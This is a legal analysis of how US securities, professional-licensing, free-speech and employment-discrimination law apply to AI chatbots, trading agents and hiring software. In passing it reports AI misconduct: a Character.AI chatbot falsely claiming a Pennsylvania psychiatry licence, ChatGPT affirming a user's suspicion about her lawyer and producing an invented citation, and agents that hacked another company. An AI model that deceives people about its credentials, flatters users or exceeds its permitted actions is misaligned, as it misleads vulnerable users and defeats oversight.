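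Lowe won. Justice John Paul Stevens concluded for the majority that Congress had wanted to regulate personal relationships between advisers and clients and leave the press alone. Every subscriber got the same newsletters from Lowe, and nobody had shown that they contained false information or promoted shares he owned. His convictions didn't matter, because "bona fide" describes the publication, not the publisher.

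Three justices agreed with the result for a different reason. Justice Byron White thought that the Act covered Lowe and that the exclusion did not protect him, but that forbidding him to publish violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. White accepted that the government can license a profession whose members give advice. In his view, someone practises that profession when they take charge of a client's affairs and claim to exercise judgement on the client's behalf, based on the client's needs. Without that personal connection, he thought, a licensing rule restricts speech.

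Both opinions therefore depend on much the same fact, whether the advice is personal. But Congress could repeal the exclusion, and an AI company that publishes impersonal market reports would then have to rely on White's constitutional argument. Only three justices signed his opinion, and courts have since disagreed about how far the right to free speech limits licensing.

White's test is also awkward to apply to a chatbot because it refers to a speaker who knows the client's circumstances. A user may tell a chatbot about a mortgage, two children and a plan to retire at 60, but probably no employee of the company will read it. The company could argue that it therefore doesn't know the user's circumstances. A court might answer that the company built and sells the software to take in such details and respond to them.

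### Lingley v. Seeking Alpha

The federal trial court in Manhattan considered customised software in *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha* (2024), a proposed class action against a financial website. The website gives paying subscribers articles by independent authors, collected ratings from Wall Street analysts, and its own computer-generated ratings. Subscribers can also link their portfolios and receive alerts about the shares they hold. The plaintiffs argued that the website was an unregistered adviser, and wanted to cancel their contracts and recover their fees.

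The judge dismissed the case. As Katten recounts, the subscribers made two main arguments against the exclusion. One was that a phrase in *Lowe* requires a publication to appear on a fixed schedule, with no issues timed to market events. The judge replied that this reading would deny the exclusion to almost every modern financial news organisation, and that it was enough for the website to sell its material openly and update it regularly.

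They also argued that the alerts were personal advice. The judge found that linking a portfolio only filtered material that any subscriber could look up, and that a reader's choice of filter did not turn "impersonal, disinterested, and generally available content" into individual advice. The judge also distinguished Seeking Alpha from services that trade automatically for their subscribers, because nobody had alleged that it could access a subscriber's money or make decisions for them.

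*Lingley* helps companies whose AI searches a fixed body of published research, because a chatbot that looks up existing ratings for the ten stocks a user owns and reports them accurately does roughly what the website's alerts did. But it is a trial court decision, so it doesn't bind other judges.

### A chatbot that knows the portfolio

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is 62, has 60% of her savings in one technology company, and wants to retire in three years. When she asks what to do, the chatbot tells her to sell half the shares over the next six months and buy a short-term bond fund. No court appears to have ruled on whether such an answer falls within the publisher's exclusion, but the facts differ from the two decided cases in several ways.

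| | Lowe's newsletters | Seeking Alpha | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the text exist before the customer asked? | Yes | Yes | No, the model wrote it in reply |
| Could other customers read it? | Yes | Yes, by searching or setting the same alerts | No, unless the company published it |
| What did the provider use about the customer? | Nothing | The list of shares in a linked portfolio | Age, savings and retirement plans |
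| Could the provider trade for the customer? | No | Not according to the complaint | No, unless she connected an account |

The company's best argument is that it offers one model to everybody and users do the tailoring through what they type. Anyone who typed the same facts would get much the same answer, just as anyone who set the same alert on Seeking Alpha would see the same rating. But a human adviser who followed a strict rulebook would also tell two identical clients the same thing, and nobody would call that adviser a publisher. The filter in *Lingley* selected from finished content, whereas the model produces its recommendation only after the user describes her situation, and the recommendation depends on that description.

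The chatbot's answer therefore looks more like the personal advice that Congress meant to regulate. Being automated is unlikely to exempt it, since robo-advisers, whose software picks and manages customers' portfolios, already register with the SEC.

The company could also lose the exclusion because of its own interests. *Lowe* protects disinterested publications, and a chatbot that steered users towards funds whose managers paid for placement would have trouble qualifying as one. An invented earnings figure is probably less damaging to the company's case, because a newspaper that prints mistakes is still a newspaper.

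Good advice depends on knowing a person's debts, income and tolerance for risk, but the more a chatbot asks about these, the more personal its answer becomes. A company that wants to stay within the exclusion therefore has a reason to collect less information about its users, which makes the answers worse.

### The commodities cases

Courts have already ruled, under a parallel law for futures, on software that told people when to trade. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates "commodity trading advisors", a term whose definition resembles that of "investment adviser" in the Advisers Act and expressly covers advice given through "electronic media".

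R and W Technical Services sold programs that produced buy and sell signals, and it advertised hypothetical profits as if traders had really earned them. The company argued that it was not an advisor because it gave nobody personal advice. In *R and W Technical Services v. CFTC* (2000), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument and upheld the finding of fraud.

*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program called Recurrence, which gave users signals to buy and sell Swiss franc futures. The seller advised customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The Second Circuit held that the seller should have registered, and that free speech was no defence to the extent that it had sold Recurrence as an automatic system. Because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically, the signals worked like commands to a machine, even though a person carried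 them out.

Neither case decides how the Advisers Act applies to chatbots. The commodities statute protects a publisher only if its trading advice is incidental to its publishing, a condition that Congress didn't attach to the Advisers Act exclusion at issue in *Lowe*. A company that sold only trading signals could hardly meet that condition. The developer of a general-purpose model might meet it, because futures are a small part of what its users ask about, but a court would also have to accept that the developer was a publisher.

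In 2000 the CFTC narrowed the registration duty by exempting advisors who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice to a client's positions or circumstances, though the rules against fraud still apply to them. The seller of a program like Recurrence that is sold in the same form to everyone would probably not need to register now. The exemption would not cover a chatbot that answered a question about a user's own futures position.

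*Vartuli* may matter more for AI agents that ask permission before each trade. A user who approves every request without reading it adds about as much judgement as Recurrence's customers did. But the court made its point about human go-betweens when deciding whether free speech protected the program, and a judge might not extend it to other questions.

### When software becomes a broker

American law treats advising people about securities and trading for them as separate activities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 generally defines a "broker" as someone whose business is "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". The definition doesn't mention advice, so a company can be an adviser without being a broker, or the reverse. Brokers normally have to register with the SEC and follow rules on handling customers' orders and money.

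On 13 April 2026, the staff of the SEC's trading division said it "will not object" if providers of certain trading software don't register as brokers, provided they meet a dozen conditions. The statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026), covers websites and apps for trading crypto assets that are legally securities. The user chooses what to buy or sell, how much and at what price. The software turns those choices into code, which the user signs with a digital wallet that only the user controls.

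Several conditions are meant to keep decisions with the user. The user must be able to change any default setting, and the provider may not urge anyone to make a particular trade. If the software shows several ways to carry out a trade, it must let the user sort them by objective factors such as price or speed. It may not add comments such as "best price" or "most reliable". It must work from objective parameters that the provider has disclosed beforehand and outsiders can check.

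An app might find three trading systems offering the same asset at $100.05, $100.10 and $100.25. It can list them from lowest to highest price, but it breaks one of the staff's conditions if it adds that the second is the most reliable, even if that is true and helpful. The staff excluded outright any provider that recommends investments, holds customers' assets, or takes or routes orders.

The ban on comments and the ban on exercising discretion are separate conditions in the staff's text. *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces*, by the law firm McDermott, connects them. It interprets the staff as signalling that a subjective ranking can amount to discretion built into the software, which brings a provider closer to being a broker even if it never holds assets or carries out a trade. This inference is plausible because a provider that decides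 which option appears as "best" has made part of the user's choice.

Many existing apps are hard to classify. Lawyers at Pillsbury describe software that calculates the best route, selects it by default and leaves the user a nominal choice in the settings. They think such software may fall in a grey area between displaying routes, which the staff allow, and routing orders, which they exclude.

The statement doesn't mention AI, and a language model would have difficulty meeting its conditions. A model ranks options for reasons that its developer may be unable to state in advance, so the ranking parameters are neither disclosed nor easy to check. A design might qualify if it used the model only to interpret a request, such as "show me the cheapest way to buy ten", and sorted the results with ordinary code. If the model's output also named an asset to buy, it would be a recommendation.

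SEC staff had historically treated a fee on each trade as a reason to require broker-dealer registration, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026). They now accept such a fee if the user pays it and it doesn't vary with the asset or the trading system. For example, an app could charge 0.5% of every trade, or $10 on a $2,000 trade, but could not take a payment from whoever receives the order.

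The statement binds nobody, lapses after five years unless the Commission acts, and applies only to crypto securities. SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026), a comment from the main trade association for American securities firms, calls the statement a major change in the SEC's interpretation of "broker" and asks for formal rulemaking. SIFMA's members are registered brokers that would compete with unregistered apps, but their objection to making the change by staff statement doesn't depend on that interest.

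### AI agents that trade for customers

In 2026, several brokerages began letting customers connect AI agents to trading accounts. Public started on 31 March and Robinhood on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, and Coinbase launched a tool for crypto on 11 June. At Robinhood, a customer can connect an agent from another company and fund a separate account for it. The agent can see all the customer's accounts but can trade only in the separate one, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell. The customer can choose to approve each trade or let the agent act alone.

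Robinhood's disclosures treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and make the customer responsible for the trades. These terms may determine whether Robinhood or the customer bears a loss, but they can't determine whether anyone had to register, because both the Advisers Act and the Exchange Act void contract terms that waive compliance with them.

Whether an AI system gives investment advice may depend on what the customer asks for. If she tells an agent to buy $50 of a fund whenever its price falls 3%, she has made the investment decision and the software carries it out, so it is hard to find any advice. If she tells it to build her a portfolio for retirement, the agent chooses the securities, and somebody may have given her personal advice. The publisher's exclusion seems a poor defence in the second case, since the court in *Lingley* relied partly on the website's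 inability to trade for its subscribers.

It is harder to say who the adviser would be. The LexBlog article names three candidates: the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it, and the firm that licenses it to customers. The developer's model chose the shares, and the customer pays the developer a subscription. But the developer may have sold a general-purpose agent without considering trading. The brokerage built the connection and profits from the trading, but it didn't choose the agent or the shares.

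On the same facts, it is unclear whether the developer is a broker. An agent that picks shares and sends an order does two things that the SEC staff excluded from their April statement, but falling outside that statement doesn't make the developer a broker. The developer holds no customer money, a registered firm carries out the trade, and the developer may earn nothing extra from it. WilmerHale cites a New York trial court that refused to treat a commission alone as enough to make a defendant a broker. That defendant had neither performed key trading functions nor recommended investments. Here the developer may earn no commission, but its agent does recommend investments.

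Daniel Gallagher, Robinhood's chief legal officer, complained in PaymentsJournal's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Buy Stocks for Users* that AI companies don't face the same rules as registered brokers and advisers when they give personal investment advice. He called it bad policy to send investors to outside sources for advice, though Robinhood has a commercial interest in giving that advice itself. His complaint describes what regulators currently enforce better than it describes the law, because a company that meets the definition of an adviser already owes an adviser's duties, whether or not it has registered.

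### What the SEC has said

Brian Daly directs the SEC division responsible for investment advisers. According to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda*, the issues he has listed as unresolved include whether an AI agent's output is investment advice and whether an AI system might itself need to register.

In a speech on 3 February 2026, Daly imagined an investment fund offering an agent trained on its legal documents to answer questions about fees, withdrawals or conflicts of interest. *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (Tunstall, 2026) reports that Daly asked whether such a tool would "require registration as an investment adviser" and called the legal questions solvable. He proposed no rule and invited firms to bring their ideas to his staff.

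Daly's agent is an easier case than one that trades, because reporting a fund's annual fee from the fund's own documents is closer to reading aloud than to advising. The difficulty would start when an investor asked whether the fund suited her, because a model trained to be helpful might well answer.

On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to ask when a trading agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They also asked whether a brokerage keeps its usual duties when a customer brings an outside agent, and whether Congress needs to change the law. They warned that agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way at once and make markets less stable.

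The members wanted answers by 31 July. No reply from the SEC appears to be public. The members also urged the Commission to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in the predictive software that brokers and advisers use, which the SEC had withdrawn in June 2025. That proposal would not have settled the registration question, because it applied to firms that were already brokers or advisers.

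The SEC's later remarks have mostly been about other matters. In October, Daly told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026). The Commission scheduled a public discussion for 9 November on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The event description, quoted in Alois's *SEC And AI* (2026), covered how firms use the technology, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support it, but not who must register. On 10 November, Bulusu's *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (2026) reported Atkins's warning that the technology depends on the quality of the data it receives.

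The Commission has also lost the member who pressed hardest to re-examine the definition of "broker". When the staff issued their April statement, Commissioner Hester Peirce urged the SEC to seek public comment on how the definition should apply to new technologies beyond crypto, according to Chapman and Cutler's *SEC Staff Provides Clarity on Broker-Dealer Registration* (2026). She left on 2 October, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that only Atkins and one other commissioner remain.

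Customers can take the adviser question to court without waiting for the SEC. Since 1979, the Supreme Court has allowed a client to sue to cancel a contract that violates the Advisers Act and to recover the fees, less the value of what the client received. The subscribers in *Lingley* asked for that remedy. A chatbot subscriber who followed a bad tip could ask for it too, and a judge would have to decide whether the company was an adviser.

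## When does an AI answer count as practising law or medicine?

In most American states, applying professional judgment to another person's particular case counts as practising law or medicine, which is illegal without a licence. Anyone may give general information about either subject. A chatbot's answer can shift from information to judgment as a user adds details. No court appears to have ruled on when a general-purpose chatbot's answers amount to practising a profession, but courts have ruled on older legal software, and two lawsuits filed in 2026 raise the question for chatbots.

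### What needs a licence

Each state writes its own definitions, and many are very broad. Nippon Life's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, quotes the Illinois Supreme Court's 1933 definition of practising law. It covers preparing court papers and legal documents of all kinds, as well as "all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters. Read literally, it might cover an accountant who explains a tax rule to a customer.

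Courts and bar associations usually narrow definitions of practising law by asking whether someone applied the law to one person's situation. For example, a leaflet explaining that landlords must normally give notice before an eviction is information. Someone who looks at a tenant's lease and eviction notice, tells her the notice is invalid and drafts her reply to the court is probably practising law.

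State medical laws commonly define the practice of medicine as diagnosing or treating disease, or prescribing drugs. The usual distinction is between general information and advice about a particular person. A web page may explain that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, but telling a man that his pain is an ulcer and he should change his tablets looks like diagnosis and treatment. The federal definition of a medical device depends on the maker's purpose, but these laws are mostly about what someone does for a patient. A company might therefore have a licensing problem even if it never meant its chatbot for medical use.

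Many licensing laws also forbid unlicensed people to present themselves as professionals. The Illinois statute, for instance, covers anyone "holding himself or herself out to provide legal services". A state that relies on such a rule doesn't have to show that any particular answer was advice.

The distinction between information and judgment works better for books than for chatbots. An author doesn't know who will read a book, so readers have to apply it to their own situations. A chatbot's answer reflects the facts its user supplies, whether or not the company intended the chatbot to give advice. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction between impersonal and personal advice in *Lowe v. SEC*, a case about investment newsletters.

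### Software that writes wills

In 1999, a federal judge in Texas applied the state's licensing law to a computer program in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology*. Parsons published Quicken Family Lawyer, which contained more than 100 legal forms, including wills and leases. The program asked users questions such as where they lived and whether they were married, suggested suitable documents, and adapted the text to their answers. The committee that enforces the licensing rules asked the court to stop Parsons from selling the program in Texas.

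The judge ruled for the committee. He found that the program adapted the form to the user, which went beyond telling people how to fill in a blank one. Parsons objected that it had no personal relationship with its customers, but the judge held that the statute didn't require one. The program's disclaimers didn't change his conclusion. He also rejected a free-speech defence, reasoning that the state was regulating unlicensed practice and not the ideas in the software.

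The Texas legislature changed the definition within months. The practice of law in Texas no longer includes selling or publishing books, forms, software and similar products if they clearly state that they are "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". A disclaimer had made no difference when the court ruled against Parsons. After the legislature changed the definition, the federal appeals court set aside that judgment.

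A chatbot with a prominent disclaimer could probably claim this exclusion in Texas, because the text covers software and products on websites. A court might still decide that answering a customer's questions for months is a service rather than a product. In a state without such an exclusion, a company would have to argue that its chatbot's answers aren't the practice of law.

Missouri law shows why the difference between a product and a service matters. In 1978 the state's Supreme Court decided that people without a law licence could sell do-it-yourself divorce kits if they gave no personal advice. LegalZoom, an online document company, relied on that rule in *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a class action by Missouri customers seeking refunds. Customers answered questions on LegalZoom's website, software put the answers into a template, and employees checked the document for spelling and completeness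 before posting it to the customer.

The federal judge accepted that LegalZoom could lawfully sell blank forms. But she thought preparing a document from a customer's answers was much like a lawyer interviewing a client and then drafting, because people had programmed the software to apply Missouri law to those answers. She refused to rule for LegalZoom on most of the claims and left them for a jury, but the parties settled before trial.

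A chatbot that drafts a court motion is closer to LegalZoom's document service than to a blank form, since the user never sees a form and the model writes the whole text. LegalZoom's staff chose the legal rules behind each template, whereas a language model's text depends on patterns from its training, and nobody at the AI company decided what a motion in Illinois should contain. The customer receives a tailored legal document either way, so this difference could help an AI company only if the legal test depends on how the document was produced.

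### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre claimed disability benefits from Nippon Life, her employer's insurer, and settled a lawsuit over them in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she had signed away that right. According to the complaint, she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. After the judge denied it, she added Nippon to a second lawsuit. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, counts more than 60 filings in total, at least one of which contained an invented citation.

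Nippon sued OpenAI in the federal trial court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It claims that OpenAI practised law without a licence, induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, and helped her abuse the legal process. It wants about $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

Dela Torre was free to write the filings herself, because anyone may represent themselves in court. Kalish argues that if an unlicensed friend had given her the same help, the friend would clearly have broken the law. The dispute is therefore about whether the law treats help from a company's software the same way.

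In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It called ChatGPT a research aid that helps people use the courts, and argued that the chatbot is "not a person" and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to rely on its output in place of professional advice.

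The "not a person" argument has limited force, because Nippon sued the company, and a company is a legal person. As for the argument about knowledge, Illinois courts generally ask whether a task *requires* legal knowledge and skill, and drafting a motion to reopen a federal case does. Under that test, it wouldn't matter whether the software that drafted the motion knows anything. OpenAI could reply that the legislature was thinking of unqualified people who exercise judgment badly, and that software doesn't exercise judgment.

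Nippon argued in its reply brief that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. It also tried to show intent by citing OpenAI's account of an incident in which AI agents, which OpenAI described as "hyperfocused" on a goal, hacked another company. Most of that argument is relevant to the other two claims. Inducing someone to break a contract requires knowledge and intent, but the licensing statute that Nippon quotes mentions neither.

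Nippon's choice of statute may hurt its case. Since 1917, a separate Illinois law has barred corporations from providing legal services, and Kalish calls it the obvious fit. Nippon relied only on the older act, which legislators wrote with unlicensed individuals in mind. Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff. In an 1841 case that Kalish recounts, the Illinois Supreme Court described the licensing rule as protecting the client from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", but Nippon was never ChatGPT's client and is complaining about help given to its opponent.

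Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability. It criticises OpenAI for advertising ChatGPT's success in the bar exam and supplying a system that wasn't designed to give legal help safely. On this view, a court could consider what safeguards OpenAI should have built without deciding what the practice of law is. But Nippon would still have to explain why a product's maker owes compensation to the other side in its customer's lawsuit.

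The judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss when Kalish wrote on 9 October, and no ruling appears to be public. A victory for Nippon could affect many people besides Dela Torre, because OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from drafting for people without lawyers in Illinois or persuade the judge to define "practising law" narrowly in the order. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

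### Chatbots posing as doctors

Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users create and talk to fictional characters, on 1 May 2026. A state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and chosen a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the investigator mentioned feeling sad, empty and tired, and the chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. The petition also says that when the investigator asked, the chatbot claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

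Pennsylvania is asking the court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. Under its Medical Practice Act, the state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Its main complaint is that the character presented itself as a licensed doctor, which avoids the hardest part of the Nippon case. If a false claim to hold a licence is enough, a judge need not decide whether suggesting depression is a diagnosis. Fortune (2026) reports that Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the case the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor.

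The weak point is whether the company or the user made the claim to be a licensed psychiatrist. Users create the characters on the site, so the company could argue that a user invented a fictional psychiatrist and the software played the part. But the company's own model produced the licence number during the conversation, and a person who feels depressed may not treat it as fiction. The problem isn't unique to one company. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) found that chatbots on five websites claimed Pennsylvania medical licences when a reporter prompted them.

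Character.AI's bankruptcy, which Futurism reported in October, complicates the case. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but usually not a state's action to enforce its regulatory laws. No ruling on the state's request appears to be public.

People hurt by medical advice from a chatbot may not need a licensing law to sue. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. An injured user has to prove that the advice caused the harm, but a state suing over a missing licence does not.

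Some legislatures no longer rely on the old definitions to regulate AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

### Utah's exceptions

Utah has gone in the other direction and allowed AI to do something that plainly needs a licence. Under a 2024 law, a state office can agree to relax rules for a company that tests an AI product under supervision. One company's AI may renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, and since October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, has been allowed to use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and that a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards up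 to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. If 2,000 patients used the service, doctors would check only some of the prescriptions for the last 1,500.

The state treated prescribing as a licensed activity and waived the usual rule for one company, one condition and a few drugs, so it didn't have to decide whether the software practises medicine. Nolla gets a much clearer answer than OpenAI has in Illinois, but only for what the state approved. A general chatbot could not easily fit such narrow terms.

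Utah can waive only its own law, and federal law separately requires the prescription to come from "a practitioner licensed by law" to administer the drug. The software has no licence in the ordinary sense. Utah might answer that its agreement with the company supplies the legal authority, or that the supervising doctor is the practitioner. The argument about the doctor is much harder to defend for the 1,501st patient than for the first 100.

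### Free speech and professional advice

Legal and medical advice consists of words, so licensing laws can conflict with the First Amendment. The outcome often depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the state must show that the law serves an important interest and fits it reasonably closely.

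*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy clinics to give their clients certain information. The state argued that speech by professionals deserves less protection, but the Supreme Court refused to recognise a general category of this kind. It accepted two narrower exceptions, for rules that require factual disclosures in commercial speech and for rules that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

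Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people who aren't lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection lawsuits. A trial judge blocked the state from enforcing its licensing rules against the programme. In *Upsolve v. James*, the Second Circuit (2025) agreed that the rules regulate speech, but held that they are content-neutral because they depend on the purpose and circumstances of a conversation, not on what the adviser tells the client. They therefore need to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back, and a new trial judge dismissed it on 6 March 2026, finding no First Amendment right to give the advice without a licence, according to an extract published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Upsolve had already asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and told the Court about the dismissal in its *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026).

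Later that month, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation and objected to Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. The lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct. Eight justices held that calling her speech a "treatment" didn't turn it into conduct, and that the ban, as applied to her, restricted speech according to viewpoint. Colorado let her support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one.

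*Chiles* doesn't clearly overrule *Upsolve*. The majority noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications and haven't dictated a professional's point of view, which describes New York's rule fairly well. But the majority also relied on an earlier case in which the Court treated a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, including advice on using international law peacefully, as a restriction on content. New York's rule also applies because of what the advice is about, so Upsolve has a reasonable argument that the rule should face strict scrutiny.

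States may be able to defend their oldest licensing rules by pointing to history. Under *NIFLA*, a long tradition of regulation may justify treating some speech differently. The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey used similar reasoning to uphold the state's licence requirement for out-of-state doctors who consult patients by video, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. Colorado's historical argument was weaker because the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that *Chiles* dramatically reduces the power to limit what professionals tell their clients, although the majority described its decision as narrow.

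Pennsylvania's chatbot case looks safest from a free-speech challenge because a false claim to hold a medical licence resembles fraud, which the First Amendment has never fully protected. An Illinois order against all tailored legal answers would be easier to attack, since it would restrict accurate advice too. Challenges to the state bans on therapy chatbots are harder to predict. The bans restrict therapy that consists only of words, as Colorado's law did for Chiles, but a ban on all AI therapy favours no viewpoint, and a state can defend it as a rule about who is qualified to provide therapy.

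### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

An AI company can use these arguments only if the First Amendment covers what its model produces. The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She said the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

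The ruling left the question open. It was a trial court's decision on a motion to dismiss, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. Other plaintiffs are raising the same issue. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

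The argument for protecting AI answers as speech is that people wrote the training text, engineers shaped how the model responds, and users read the answers for the same reasons they read books. The argument against is that no person chose the words or meant anything by a particular answer. OpenAI's defence in the Nippon case makes protection harder for the company to claim, because a judge who accepts that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge or skill has less reason to treat its legal answers as OpenAI's own expression. OpenAI could still rely on its users' right to receive information, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote the answer.

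## When is a company that supplies AI the legal agent of its customer?

American job-discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer as well as the employer itself. If an employer delegates part of its hiring to a software company, that company may therefore be liable to the applicants. A federal trial judge has accepted this theory against Workday, but only as plausible based on what the applicants allege. No appeals court appears to have considered it for AI software.

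Three federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race and sex, among other things; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Each binds employers above a certain size. "Agent" here has its legal meaning, a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. In the Workday case, the supposed agent is Workday itself, however independently its software works.

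An applicant rejected by a program could sue the employer instead of the supplier, but a single rejection is weak evidence of bias, and the employer may not know how the program works. Judge Rita Lin asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a supplier that sells employers a screening tool, knowing but not telling them that it rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyers conceded that an applicant could not sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what the tool did. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case if the supplier weren't.

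### From "employment agency" to "agent"

Derek Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting any of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

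Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant. He first argued that Workday was an "employment agency", a separate category that the three laws also cover. Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, his second complaint added the theories that Workday was its customers' agent and that it was an "indirect employer" with power to interfere between applicants and employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief arguing that Mobley had plausibly alleged all three theories.

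In July 2024, Lin's ruling on the second complaint, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), rejected the employment-agency theory for good. The statutes define an agency as someone who regularly "procures" workers or jobs, which she took to mean finding them. Mobley had found the advertisements himself, and Workday became involved only once he decided to apply, so its screening did not count as procuring.

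Lin accepted the agent theory because federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that a company is an employer's agent when it takes over functions that employers traditionally perform. In one of those cases, from 1982, a pension administrator had used life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments than women. Lin pointed out that the judges had considered which function the employer handed over, not how the administrator did the calculation. If the method mattered, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation. Rejecting job applicants is also a traditional employer function, and she thought that treating software differently from people would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She didn't need to decide on the indirect-employer theory.

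Lin let Mobley pursue a claim of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone meant it to. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended that harm.

The order was a ruling on allegations, and Mobley's timing evidence has another possible explanation. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application, but Workday's software might only have applied a simple rule set by the employer, such as refusing anyone who lacks a certain licence. Under Lin's reasoning, that wouldn't make Workday an agent.

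### The 1.1 billion applications

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley's age claim to go forward as a *collective action*, which people with similar claims must choose to join. At this first of two steps, the judge asks little more than whether the claims plausibly belong together, and the only effect is that possible members receive notice of the case. At the second step, after the parties have exchanged evidence, the company can ask the judge to break up the group.

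Chang describes the group as covering about 1.1 billion "processed" applications, while other accounts say "rejected". Lin used "rejected" in her order when quoting Workday's brief. Workday had argued that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" and that notice might therefore invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. The figure counts applications rather than people, and it would include applications that a recruiter read and rejected by clicking a button, not only those rejected by AI.

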